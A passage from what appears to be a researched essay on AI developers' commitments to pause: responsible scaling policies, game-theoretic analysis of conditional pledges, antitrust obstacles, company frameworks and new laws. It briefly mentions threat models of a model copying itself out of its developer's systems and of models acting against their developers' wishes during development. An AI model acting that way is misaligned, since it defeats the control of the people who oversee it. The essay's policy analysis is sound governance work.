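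The same problem came up in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a dialogue between two AI safety researchers. One disliked the name because it implied that scaling was the normal course and that a company could do it responsibly, and proposed "Conditional Pause Commitments" instead. Companies would state when they would stop and when they would resume, and outsiders could criticise those conditions. The other preferred the new name but pointed out that it left out safeguards, which determine whether a pause is necessary.

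The two researchers also discussed the difference between a document that predicts what a company will do and one that binds it. If companies cannot revise a policy without appearing to break a promise, they have a reason to keep their hardest decisions out of it. The sceptic thought Anthropic had done this with ASL-4. Both gave roughly 60 percent odds that Anthropic would publish ASL-4 tests and some specific safeguards within two years, assuming no model reached ASL-3 in that time.

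### Reasons to pause alone, and reasons not to

Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. One reason for a company to do this is that it shows other companies a pause is possible and gives regulators a working standard to copy. Hubinger thought governments were very good at dealing with an industry in which 80 percent of companies had accepted safety standards and the rest were going ahead without them. For this to work, the example has to spread before the paused company loses its influence. In October 2023, Anthropic was the only developer with an RSP, so the industry was far from 80 percent.

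A promise to pause alone is also more credible because it is easier to check. Outsiders need to know whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are ready. If the promise also depends on rivals, the company has to judge those rivals, and it can do so in its own favour. A pause that sets the company back is also better evidence of concern than a call for regulation, as long as outsiders can distinguish it from a technical delay.

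The most direct reason to pause alone is that a company cannot lose control of a dangerous model it has not built, and nobody can steal one from it. Under an absolute standard of risk, that is reason enough, even if a rival builds an equivalent model a month later.

The main argument against pausing alone is that it lets the least careful companies set the pace of development. Staff, customers and political influence may also move to them. Anthropic adopted this argument in 2026, when it gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally. The argument depends on rivals being close behind and less careful, and on the careful company being able to do some good by staying ahead. A company is badly placed to judge whether it is more careful than its rivals or whether its staying ahead does any good. One of the researchers in the dialogue on RSPs later wrote that companies probably would not pause unilaterally,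 and that voluntary policies were useful mainly for building consensus and encouraging work on safeguards.

Safety researchers may also need access to the most capable models. Karnofsky reported the view that scaling makes safety research easier because much of it works better with more advanced systems. A LessWrong participant worried that a rule requiring proof of safety before any scaling might be impossible to satisfy if the proof required a larger model. This argument assumes that researchers would learn more from a new model than from extra time with the old one. Karnofsky himself thought they could already learn a huge amount from the models of 2023. A company that pauses training can usually keep studying its existing model, so its researchers would be at a disadvantage only once rivals had much more capable ones.

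Christiano also argued that if the West paused large training runs while chip production continued, developers could catch up very quickly afterwards, and work might move in the meantime to countries with laxer rules. He called the overall effect on risk ambiguous. A commenter objected that the research group AI Impacts had found no historical precedent for this kind of rebound, and that continued scaling itself funds more chips. Cheaper and better chips would make a pause set a single company back less, because they would help it catch up.

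Participants in the 2023 debate said little about the size of a company's lead. A developer whose pause is shorter than its lead stays ahead of less careful rivals, so the argument against pausing alone is strongest when a company has no lead or its pause would outlast the lead. A company could account for this with a competitor-conditional pause, promising to stop only while its rivals are far enough behind.

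### A game with two developers

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead treats the race as a collective action problem, in which all companies would be better off cooperating but each expects to gain by defecting. A small game illustrates this and shows what a conditional pledge can change. Two developers each choose to pause or race, and the numbers represent how much each developer values the result.

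| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 3 for each | 0 for the developer, 4 for the rival |
| **Developer races** | 4 for the developer, 0 for the rival | 1 for each |

If the rival pauses, the developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If the rival races, the developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better either way, so both race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both paused.

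Now suppose that each can sign a binding pledge to pause if the other signs the same pledge. There are two possibilities for a developer that is deciding whether to sign:

- If the rival signs, signing gives the developer 3, because both must pause. Refusing leaves both free to race, and it gets 1.
- If the rival refuses, the pledge has no effect. Both race, and the developer gets 1 whether it signs or not.

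Signing therefore never leaves the developer worse off, and leaves it better off if the rival also signs. A unilateral pause is worse because it gives the developer a payoff of 0 if the rival races.

The result assumes that a developer races whenever the pledge does not bind it. If a rival has already promised to pause unconditionally, the developer gets 4 by refusing to sign and only 3 by signing. So a unilateral promise can weaken the incentive for others to make a conditional one. A company could limit this effect by promising a short pause on its own and a longer one if its rivals joined.

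Supporters of unilateral pauses can reasonably dispute the value of 0 for pausing alone. A developer might value it at 2 if it has a lead to spend or cares enough about not causing a catastrophe itself. It would then rather pause than race if its rival raced, since racing would be worth only 1, but it would still prefer to race if its rival paused. If both developers felt this way, one would probably pause while the other raced, and each would want to be the one racing.

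Real pledges are not perfectly binding, so a developer may sign and then race in secret. Suppose its rival honours the pledge and detects the cheating with probability *p*, after which both race and get 1. A cheater who escapes detection gets 4. On average, cheating is worth

4 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 4 − 3*p*.

Honouring the pledge is worth 3, and breaking it is worth 4 − 3*p* on average, where *p* is the probability of detection. Honouring it is therefore the better choice only if *p* is greater than one third.

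The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If getting ahead alone were worth 8 instead of 4, the chance of detection would have to be above about 71 percent. If both developers considered an open race disastrous and valued it at −5, a chance above about 11 percent would be enough, because returning to the race would be a much worse punishment.

Late detection also weakens the pledge. If a cheater keeps half of its extra gain after its rival finds out, its payoff is 2.5 when caught, and the probability of detection needed to deter cheating rises to two thirds. This matters for AI because a company caught near the end of a training run might already have most of a new model.

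These figures apply to a developer that trusts its rival to comply. With a detection probability of 40 percent, honouring the pledge is in the developer's interest only if it thinks there is less than a one in four chance that its rival is cheating. Two companies could therefore sign in good faith and then both cheat because each suspects the other.

The game has only two developers. In reality there are more, and a company that stayed outside the agreement could overtake everyone in it. Campos dealt with this by requiring every company above a certain size to join. The developers in the game also have no leads, choose only once and know what each outcome is worth. The public has no say, even though it would bear most of the harm. The payoffs stay fixed as models improve, although *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that a widening safety gap can lead developers to switch from pausing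 to racing.

Felstead cites another formal model, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), for the claim that enmity between competing AI teams can increase the risk of disaster. In the two-developer game, a company that enjoyed seeing its rival lose would value getting ahead at more than 4, so the rival would need a better chance of detecting cheating for the pledge to hold.

### Coordinated pausing

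A working agreement would also have to specify when everyone stops. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls it the most developed pause proposal and describes the following steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
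3. Other developers receive a notification and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
5. The developers resume work once they meet defined safety thresholds.

The third step is the main difference from Anthropic's policy. Under version 1.0, a company that found a danger in its own model would stop while its rivals continued. In coordinated pausing, the rivals stop too, so the company does not lose its lead by reporting the result and has less reason to explain it away. But its rivals would then be tempted to argue that their own models are not similar enough for the pause to apply.

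Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, which differ in what obliges a developer to stop. According to Felstead, this difference largely determines each version's legal risk in the United States.

| Version | Why a developer pauses | Risk under competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | It decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | It has promised the other developers | High, because competitors have agreed to restrict supply |
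| Shared auditor | Its contract with an auditor that tests all the participants requires it | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still real |
| Legal requirement | The law requires it | Largely absent |

### The competition-law problem

A joint pause looks like the kind of agreement between rivals that competition law is meant to stop. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on such agreements, prohibits conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms, but they condemn some as illegal "per se", without considering the justification. Felstead explains that agreements to limit output are a standard example of the second kind, and that a promise among AI companies to stop developing and releasing products could easily count as one.

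The rule of reason might not protect a pause either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause with a specific trigger, because an AI catastrophe would mainly harm people who had no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

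In the two-developer game, a pledge holds only if cheating is likely enough to be detected. Notification, verification and penalties are the obvious ways to achieve that, but Felstead points out that all three would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. A shared auditor avoids direct promises between companies, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output. Voluntary pausing is the safest version legally, but it leaves each company facing the risks of pausing alone.

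Even OpenAI's 2018 promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a project close to AGI could raise antitrust problems. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead argues that OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but that assisting a competitor would presumably require the competitor's consent. Stopping and assisting together might amount to an agreement to restrict output.

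Researchers already knew of this difficulty. In 2021, Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* described a critical tension between competition law and cooperation on AI safety, and Campos included the government's approval in his proposed pledge. The legal position became less certain in December 2024, when the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described kinds of cooperation that were unlikely to cause legal trouble.

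Felstead suggests several remedies. The agencies could issue new guidelines, a company could ask the Department of Justice to review a specific proposal in advance, or Congress could amend a law that protects joint research. That law excludes agreements that restrict output, so he would add a narrow exception for temporary, reviewable restrictions with a demonstrable link to safety.

In 2026, company leaders began offering to slow down if others did. In September, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Meanwhile, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption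 Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration likened the request to digging a moat to keep competitors out.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Ferguson had voted against withdrawing the collaboration guidelines in 2024, which had given Felstead some hope of new ones. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' request a ruse. Their suspicion is understandable, since a broad exemption could protect ordinary collusion as well as a pause. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law could accommodate safety agreements or whether the agencies needed to clarify it.

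A law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would avoid most of the problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. It would also let legislators, rather than companies, set the terms of the pause. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution and, as of June 2026, the least likely in the near term.

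## If-then commitments spread to other companies and into law (December 2023 to 2025)

OpenAI published its own framework three months after Anthropic. By late 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with published policies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Most of these companies described dangerous abilities and the safeguards each ability would require. They differed much more on what they would have to stop doing if those safeguards were missing.

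### The first frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models acting autonomously. OpenAI would score each model's risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. Based on the scores with safeguards, it would release only models that scored medium or lower and continue developing only those that scored high or lower.

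OpenAI defined deployment as release for use outside the company, so the company itself could use a model that scored high as long as its security was strong enough. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, by contrast, treated internal use as deployment.

In OpenAI's example of the halt, its staff discover a better way of prompting models and forecast that a model in training will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. If the chief executive agrees with the forecast, OpenAI stops training that model, except for work that makes it safer, until safeguards bring its score down from critical to high. Halting on a forecast partly answers Aguirre's objection that developers will recognise a danger only after reaching it, though it depends on the forecast being right.

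The chief executive, or someone they chose, would make these decisions by default. An internal Safety Advisory Group would advise on decisions but could not block them, and the board could reverse them. OpenAI told the group to prefer measures that disrupted the business as little as possible and described pausing as a "last resort" that might be necessary.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the framework in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, but thought its critical thresholds were too high and that it relied on OpenAI honouring its spirit. The autonomy threshold supports the first complaint, because by the time a model reached it, it might be too late to stop. A model reached the critical level if it could copy itself out of OpenAI's systems despite the security in place at the time, or do AI research with no human help.

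Google DeepMind (2024) published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework the following May and called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model would reach one of them if it could help an amateur develop a known biological weapon, and another if it could roughly triple the pace of algorithmic progress at a leading AI company.

If a model triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would either "put on hold" further deployment or development or take additional steps, such as writing more precise tests. The second option makes this promise weaker than Anthropic's. Anthropic could also conclude that a test was too cautious, but it had to pause training while it investigated. Google DeepMind did not specify which safeguards each threshold required or who would decide on a halt.

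Google DeepMind also aimed to test less often, after every sixfold increase in effective compute, compared with fourfold at Anthropic and twofold at OpenAI. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, those intervals would be about 9.3, 7.2 and 3.6 months, respectively. Anthropic had chosen a sixfold safety buffer, and Google DeepMind would need a larger one because its tests were so far apart. It promised an "adequate" buffer but gave no figure. It also planned a test for every three months of fine-tuning.

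### The Seoul commitments and Meta

Later that May, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how it would keep risks below them. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep risks below those thresholds. The companies agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

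This was the widest promise to stop that developers had yet made, and one of the least specific. Each company would choose its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and would judge for itself whether it had crossed them. A company could comply by setting a threshold it never expected to reach. The commitments did give outsiders a deadline they could cite, and several companies published their safety frameworks just before it.

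Meta, which had made the weights of many of its models free to download, published its Frontier AI Framework a week before the French summit. Meta began with catastrophic scenarios, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and asked how much a model would contribute to each. It classed a model as high risk, and would not release it, if the model would significantly help someone with a scenario but not be enough to carry it out. If a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, Meta classed it as critical and would stop developing it unless the risk could be reduced. The word "uniquely" means that the danger has to come from Meta's model and not from tools people already have, which makes the threshold hard to meet.

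The table compares what each text required when the safeguards were not ready.

| Text | Trigger | What stops | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | High risk remaining after safeguards | Release | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision |
| | Critical risk remaining after safeguards | Further development, except safety work | The same |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | A warning that a model is approaching a Critical Capability Level | Deployment or development, unless the company takes other steps | Not specified |
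| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Risk that no safeguard can keep below the company's own threshold | Development or deployment | Each company |
| Meta, February 2025 | High risk: significant help with a catastrophic scenario | Release | Meta's leadership |
| | Critical risk: the model would uniquely enable the scenario | Development | The same |

OpenAI and Meta both committed to halting release at one level of danger and halting development only at the next level up. A developer following either policy would therefore start using its lead for safety work only at the most extreme level of danger, and would have less time left to use it.

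### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed their terms

In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) repeated that it would not release models rated above medium risk or develop models rated above high risk, but it replaced both limits two months later.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, has only two levels, High and Critical, which describe what a model can do without safeguards. OpenAI can release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under the first version, OpenAI could already release a model with high-risk abilities if safeguards brought its score down to medium. The second version replaces that required score with a judgement that the safeguards are good enough. Fortune (2025) reported this as a move from refusing to release anything above medium risk to considering high-risk models, which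 makes the change sound larger than it is.

The safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman thought the new structure was more sensible, but he wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not said how confident it needed to be in its safeguards, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

At the Critical level, the second version says OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is the most direct order to stop in any OpenAI policy. Read literally, it lets OpenAI end the halt by writing the standard, but the document also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so a written standard alone should not be enough. OpenAI left the details open because it expected to update the framework before any of its models became that capable.

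OpenAI reached its highest threshold before it had finished deciding what that threshold should require. In August 2026, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced stricter security and a pause of the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, but not a halt to all development of the model. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. It released Astra on 3 September, still using the 2025 thresholds, and its *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level.

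Google DeepMind has revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* three times. Version 3.1 (2026) requires safeguards against misuse only before the company releases a model externally. Models that can greatly speed up AI research also need safeguards before high-risk internal use. Security is the only protection Google DeepMind requires for further development, and it can accept a lower security level than it recommends if it judges that level adequate.

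This is roughly the division that METR and Anthropic had made in 2023. The reasoning is sound for misuse, since customers cannot misuse an unreleased model. It is less convincing for a model that might act against its developer's wishes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) points out that such a model can cause harm during development, even if no malicious person ever uses it.

### Karnofsky's account of the form

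Holden Karnofsky described the idea these policies share in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. He called the policies "if-then commitments" and used "tripwire" for the ability that triggers the safeguards.

In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to guide someone through making and releasing a weapon capable of mass casualties. That person might have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model would cross the tripwire if it gave such a person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent.

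As in METR's bioweapons example, the developer would then need reliable protection against misuse and strong security for the weights. If it could not provide both, Karnofsky thought it should not deploy the model or even keep a copy. The rule against keeping a copy is stricter than most company policies. It would probably mean pausing development at the first warning signs, since a developer that waited until a model crossed the tripwire would already have a model it was not supposed to keep.

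The most informative test would be to ask people without expertise to make a real weapon, give half of them the model, and compare the results. Nobody can do this safely, so Karnofsky described several substitutes:

- Participants could attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless organism. This would still be slow and expensive.
- A human expert could play the part of a future AI model and advise novices by text message. Researchers would learn where novices get stuck, and could turn the conversations into automated tests.
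- Developers could ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. This is cheap, and most testing in 2024 worked this way.

A model that fails the easy tests, such as basic laboratory questions, probably can't guide someone through making a weapon, but a model that passes them may or may not be able to. As models improve, they start passing these tests, and developers need more expensive ones to assess the danger. If those aren't ready, a developer has to choose between treating the model as dangerous and arguing that it isn't.

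Karnofsky did not expect voluntary policies to keep risks low for long, because companies would not give up large commercial opportunities and more of them would become able to build dangerous models. He saw the policies as prototypes that would let companies try out different thresholds, tests and safeguards for a year or two, before industry standards and outside audits followed. Regulation could come after that, "imaginably" about two years after he wrote. He thought regulators should ultimately be stricter with developers than developers would be with themselves, but that it was too early to require specific commitments by law.

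This plan is reasonable if companies make the prototypes firmer as they learn. But companies could also loosen them, because a company that tries out a rule may mainly learn that it is inconvenient.

### Anthropic replaces numbers with judgement

Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, after a year's experience with it. The company stopped assigning each model to a level and began listing capability thresholds separately from the safeguards they required. A model might need the stricter ASL-3 security measures, the ASL-3 deployment measures, or both.

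The weapons threshold, unfinished in 2023, was now defined as a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The autonomy threshold no longer included a number. The ability to do tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours was now only a checkpoint for closer examination, and the thresholds that required better safeguards concerned automating or greatly accelerating AI research.

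Anthropic made similar changes to the safeguards. It no longer required "many dozens of hours" of expert testing, but had to make the case that the safeguards would withstand persistent attempts at misuse. In a separate statement that it labelled non-binding, it described the specific protections it was building, such as automated filters that check requests and answers in real time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether the evidence was good enough. Anthropic would still pause training of a model that needed ASL-3 security if that security was not ready.

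Anthropic cited its own lapses as a reason for the greater flexibility. Besides the late tests and the missing buffer, it had replaced the placeholder tasks for autonomy with tests it considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six so its staff would not have to rush them.

These examples partly support Anthropic's case, because following the policy exactly would have meant using worse tests or rushing good ones. But people could identify the lapses only because the policy set fixed numbers. Outsiders can check whether a test was three days late much more easily than they can show that Anthropic weighed all the evidence and reached the wrong conclusion.

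In March 2025, version 2.1 made the later thresholds more detailed. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. It also separated the ability to automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher from the ability to accelerate AI progress dramatically. Anthropic committed to reevaluating its thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards, which was a looser promise than version 1.0's deadline for defining ASL-4.

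### The first use of ASL-3

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's tests could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, as they had for earlier models, so the company treated the threshold as crossed while it continued to investigate. The deployment measures focused on stopping the model from helping with weapons of mass destruction, and included filters like those Anthropic had described in October.

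Anthropic did not need to pause because it had the safeguards ready at release, as the policy intended. This is the best evidence from this period that an if-then commitment changed what a company did. Anthropic might have built some of the same protections anyway, but it had named the standard in 2023 and then applied it to a model whose danger was uncertain, even though the filters blocked some users' harmless requests.

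The security side is harder to assess because Anthropic had changed the standard eight days earlier. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, amended a footnote about which thieves ASL-3 security had to stop. The footnote had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

Ryan Greenblatt criticised the timing, arguing that a company should not lower a requirement in its safety policy at the last minute so that it can meet it. Anthropic called the change a minor revision. That description has some merit, since ASL-3 had always been aimed mainly at criminals and terrorists, and the old version already excluded the most capable insiders. But the change could still matter, because stealing the weights may be easiest for an employee with the right access.

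Anthropic did not show publicly that it had already met the older standard. The amendment made no difference to the release if the company had met that standard. Otherwise, without the amendment, Anthropic would have had to improve its security, find an equivalent temporary measure or delay the model. Changing a footnote would then have spared it a possible delay, the first that the policy could have caused.

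### What the law requires

California became the first American state to give company frameworks legal force when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law took effect in January 2026. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

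SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. In it, the developer must explain how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it chooses safeguards, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe how it protects unreleased weights. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

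The law lets developers set their own thresholds and does not require them to pause. Under it, California can penalise a company for continuing to train past a certain point only if the company promised in its framework to halt there.

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it did not require them to stop training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to that of California's law. The amended law requires a published framework, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

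The European Union came closest to imposing a duty to pause. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must write a framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk. It may go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take steps such as adding safeguards or withholding the model before it proceeds.

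The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains an if-then commitment backed by regulators, but each company still sets its own criteria and is the first to apply them. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign still have to meet the AI Act's requirements by other means. From August 2026, the European Commission could fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover and could ask them to restrict or withdraw a model.

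| Law or code | Published framework | Duty to follow it | Duty to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Required | Yes | None, unless the company promises one |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Required | Yes | None, unless the company promises one |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories give it to the regulator and publish a summary where necessary | Yes, for signatories | Signatories may not proceed while they judge the risk unacceptable |

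Karnofsky had hoped that regulators would take the commitments that worked and make them stricter. The two American states mostly required companies to publish and keep commitments, and let the companies decide how strict to make them.

### Why a binding framework may be a vaguer one

A legal duty to follow one's own framework makes an existing promise more credible, which helps with the time inconsistency problem. It also makes firm promises legally riskier. Suppose one company promises to stop training at a particular test score, and another promises to take "appropriate measures". If both reach that score and continue training, only the first has clearly broken the law. This gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vaguer wording in the next draft.

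An early dispute over SB 53 concerned this kind of wording. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High cybersecurity abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by failing to apply the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act autonomously over long periods, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

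The Midas Project has a reasonable argument based on the text. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, and the requirement doesn't mention autonomy. Long-range autonomy appears in the neighbouring description of the risk. OpenAI may have meant to connect the two, but a reader would have to infer that.

Three months later, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It is the company's official framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU Code, and OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements". OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework for its own practices, including those that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic had already made the same division in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework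 for California alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The two OpenAI documents describe nearly the same dangerous cyber abilities, but only the Preparedness Framework orders a halt to development when a model has them. In the legal document's section on safeguards, OpenAI rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high, but says only that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved" for further development. This implies that OpenAI might have to stop developing a riskier model, but a prosecutor would find that much harder to enforce than an explicit order to halt.

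OpenAI did not attribute the split to the Midas Project's allegation, and there are ordinary reasons for it, such as the laws defining catastrophic risk differently from the company's policy. The split still puts the clearest promise to stop in a document that OpenAI does not offer as its legal framework. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which gives California another way to act on such promises. The state would have to show that the company had misled people about what it was doing, so a company that openly rewrote its policy before breaking the original promise would have a good defence.

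## Clauses that let a developer relax safeguards when rivals lack them (October 2024 to 2025)

Anthropic added a relaxation clause to its policy in October 2024, and OpenAI did the same in April 2025. Such a clause lets a developer lower its own safeguards, without rewriting its policy, if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. Several other companies adopted vaguer wording that could have a similar effect. If a developer lowers the standard that its safeguards have to meet, a pause can end early or never begin.

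### From an emergency exception to a footnote

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, already included a narrow exception for an imminent catastrophe, such as one threatened by a rogue state. Anthropic said it would use the exception only in consultation with governments and make its case publicly as far as it could.

In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced this exception with a footnote to its rules on changing the policy. The footnote covers the case where another developer passes, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because its own models would add little risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to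 regulate.

This test is much easier to meet because an ordinary competitor could trigger it, even without a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic also no longer promised to consult a government before acting, and it left the footnote out of its list of the new version's most notable changes.

The reasoning behind the exception changed as well. In 2023, Anthropic imagined that a careful developer might have to move fast to protect everyone else, much like the exception that Campos called the "white knight clause". In 2024, it argued that a careful developer's safeguards achieve little once a careless developer has the same capability. *Anthropic announcing our updated responsible scaling policy*, a forum post about the update, argued that Anthropic should distinguish between these two cases. A company trying to beat worse companies might be right to take a large risk, so it does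 not matter much whether its own contribution to the risk is small, while a company that stays behind the frontier can only argue that it adds little risk.

The post accepted the footnote's idea but called for a much more prominent warning. For example, Anthropic could publish how many deaths a year it expected its models to cause and explain that the risk was justified only because inaction was more dangerous.

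The footnote could have made a pause much shorter. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a careless rival and needs nine months to finish its security. Under version 1.0, it would have to stop training for all nine months, and the rival would overtake it after six. Under version 2.0, it could wait until the rival was about to cross the threshold, perhaps in the fifth or sixth month, then lower the security requirement and resume. It would use up most of its lead but would not have to fall behind. Anthropic's pause was still unilateral by default, but the footnote let the company end it early depending on what competitors did.

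Anthropic did not specify a separate procedure for using the clause. The footnote is part of the rules on policy changes, so relaxing safeguards under it would presumably need the board's approval, like any other amendment.

### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI put its clause in the second version of the Preparedness Framework, under the heading "Marginal risk". It applies if another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI could then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on four conditions:

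- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

As written, these terms are stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI has to check that its added risk would be small, which Anthropic assumed. OpenAI also has to keep its safeguards above the rival's level, which Anthropic did not require of itself. However, OpenAI's clause has no equivalent to Anthropic's promise to lobby for regulation.

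OpenAI's announcement of the framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the trigger slightly more narrowly, as a rival releasing a high-risk system. The difference affects how well outsiders can check OpenAI's reasoning, because they can test a released model but know very little about one still in development.

OpenAI's chief executive would also decide, as usual, whether the company had met the conditions. No outside body would have to confirm that the rival's safeguards were weaker.

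The framework also includes a less conspicuous comparison with rivals. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI attached none of the four conditions to this step, so a rival's poor safeguards could affect what OpenAI regards as sufficient without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it.

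The clause might also shorten a halt at the Critical level, because OpenAI could specify adequate safeguards sooner if it lowered the standard for adequacy. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported in Fortune that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical models, but its four conditions rule out simply matching whatever a rival does, which the Fortune description makes it sound like OpenAI could do.

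### How other companies compare themselves with rivals

In October 2025, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, published the policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025). It found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

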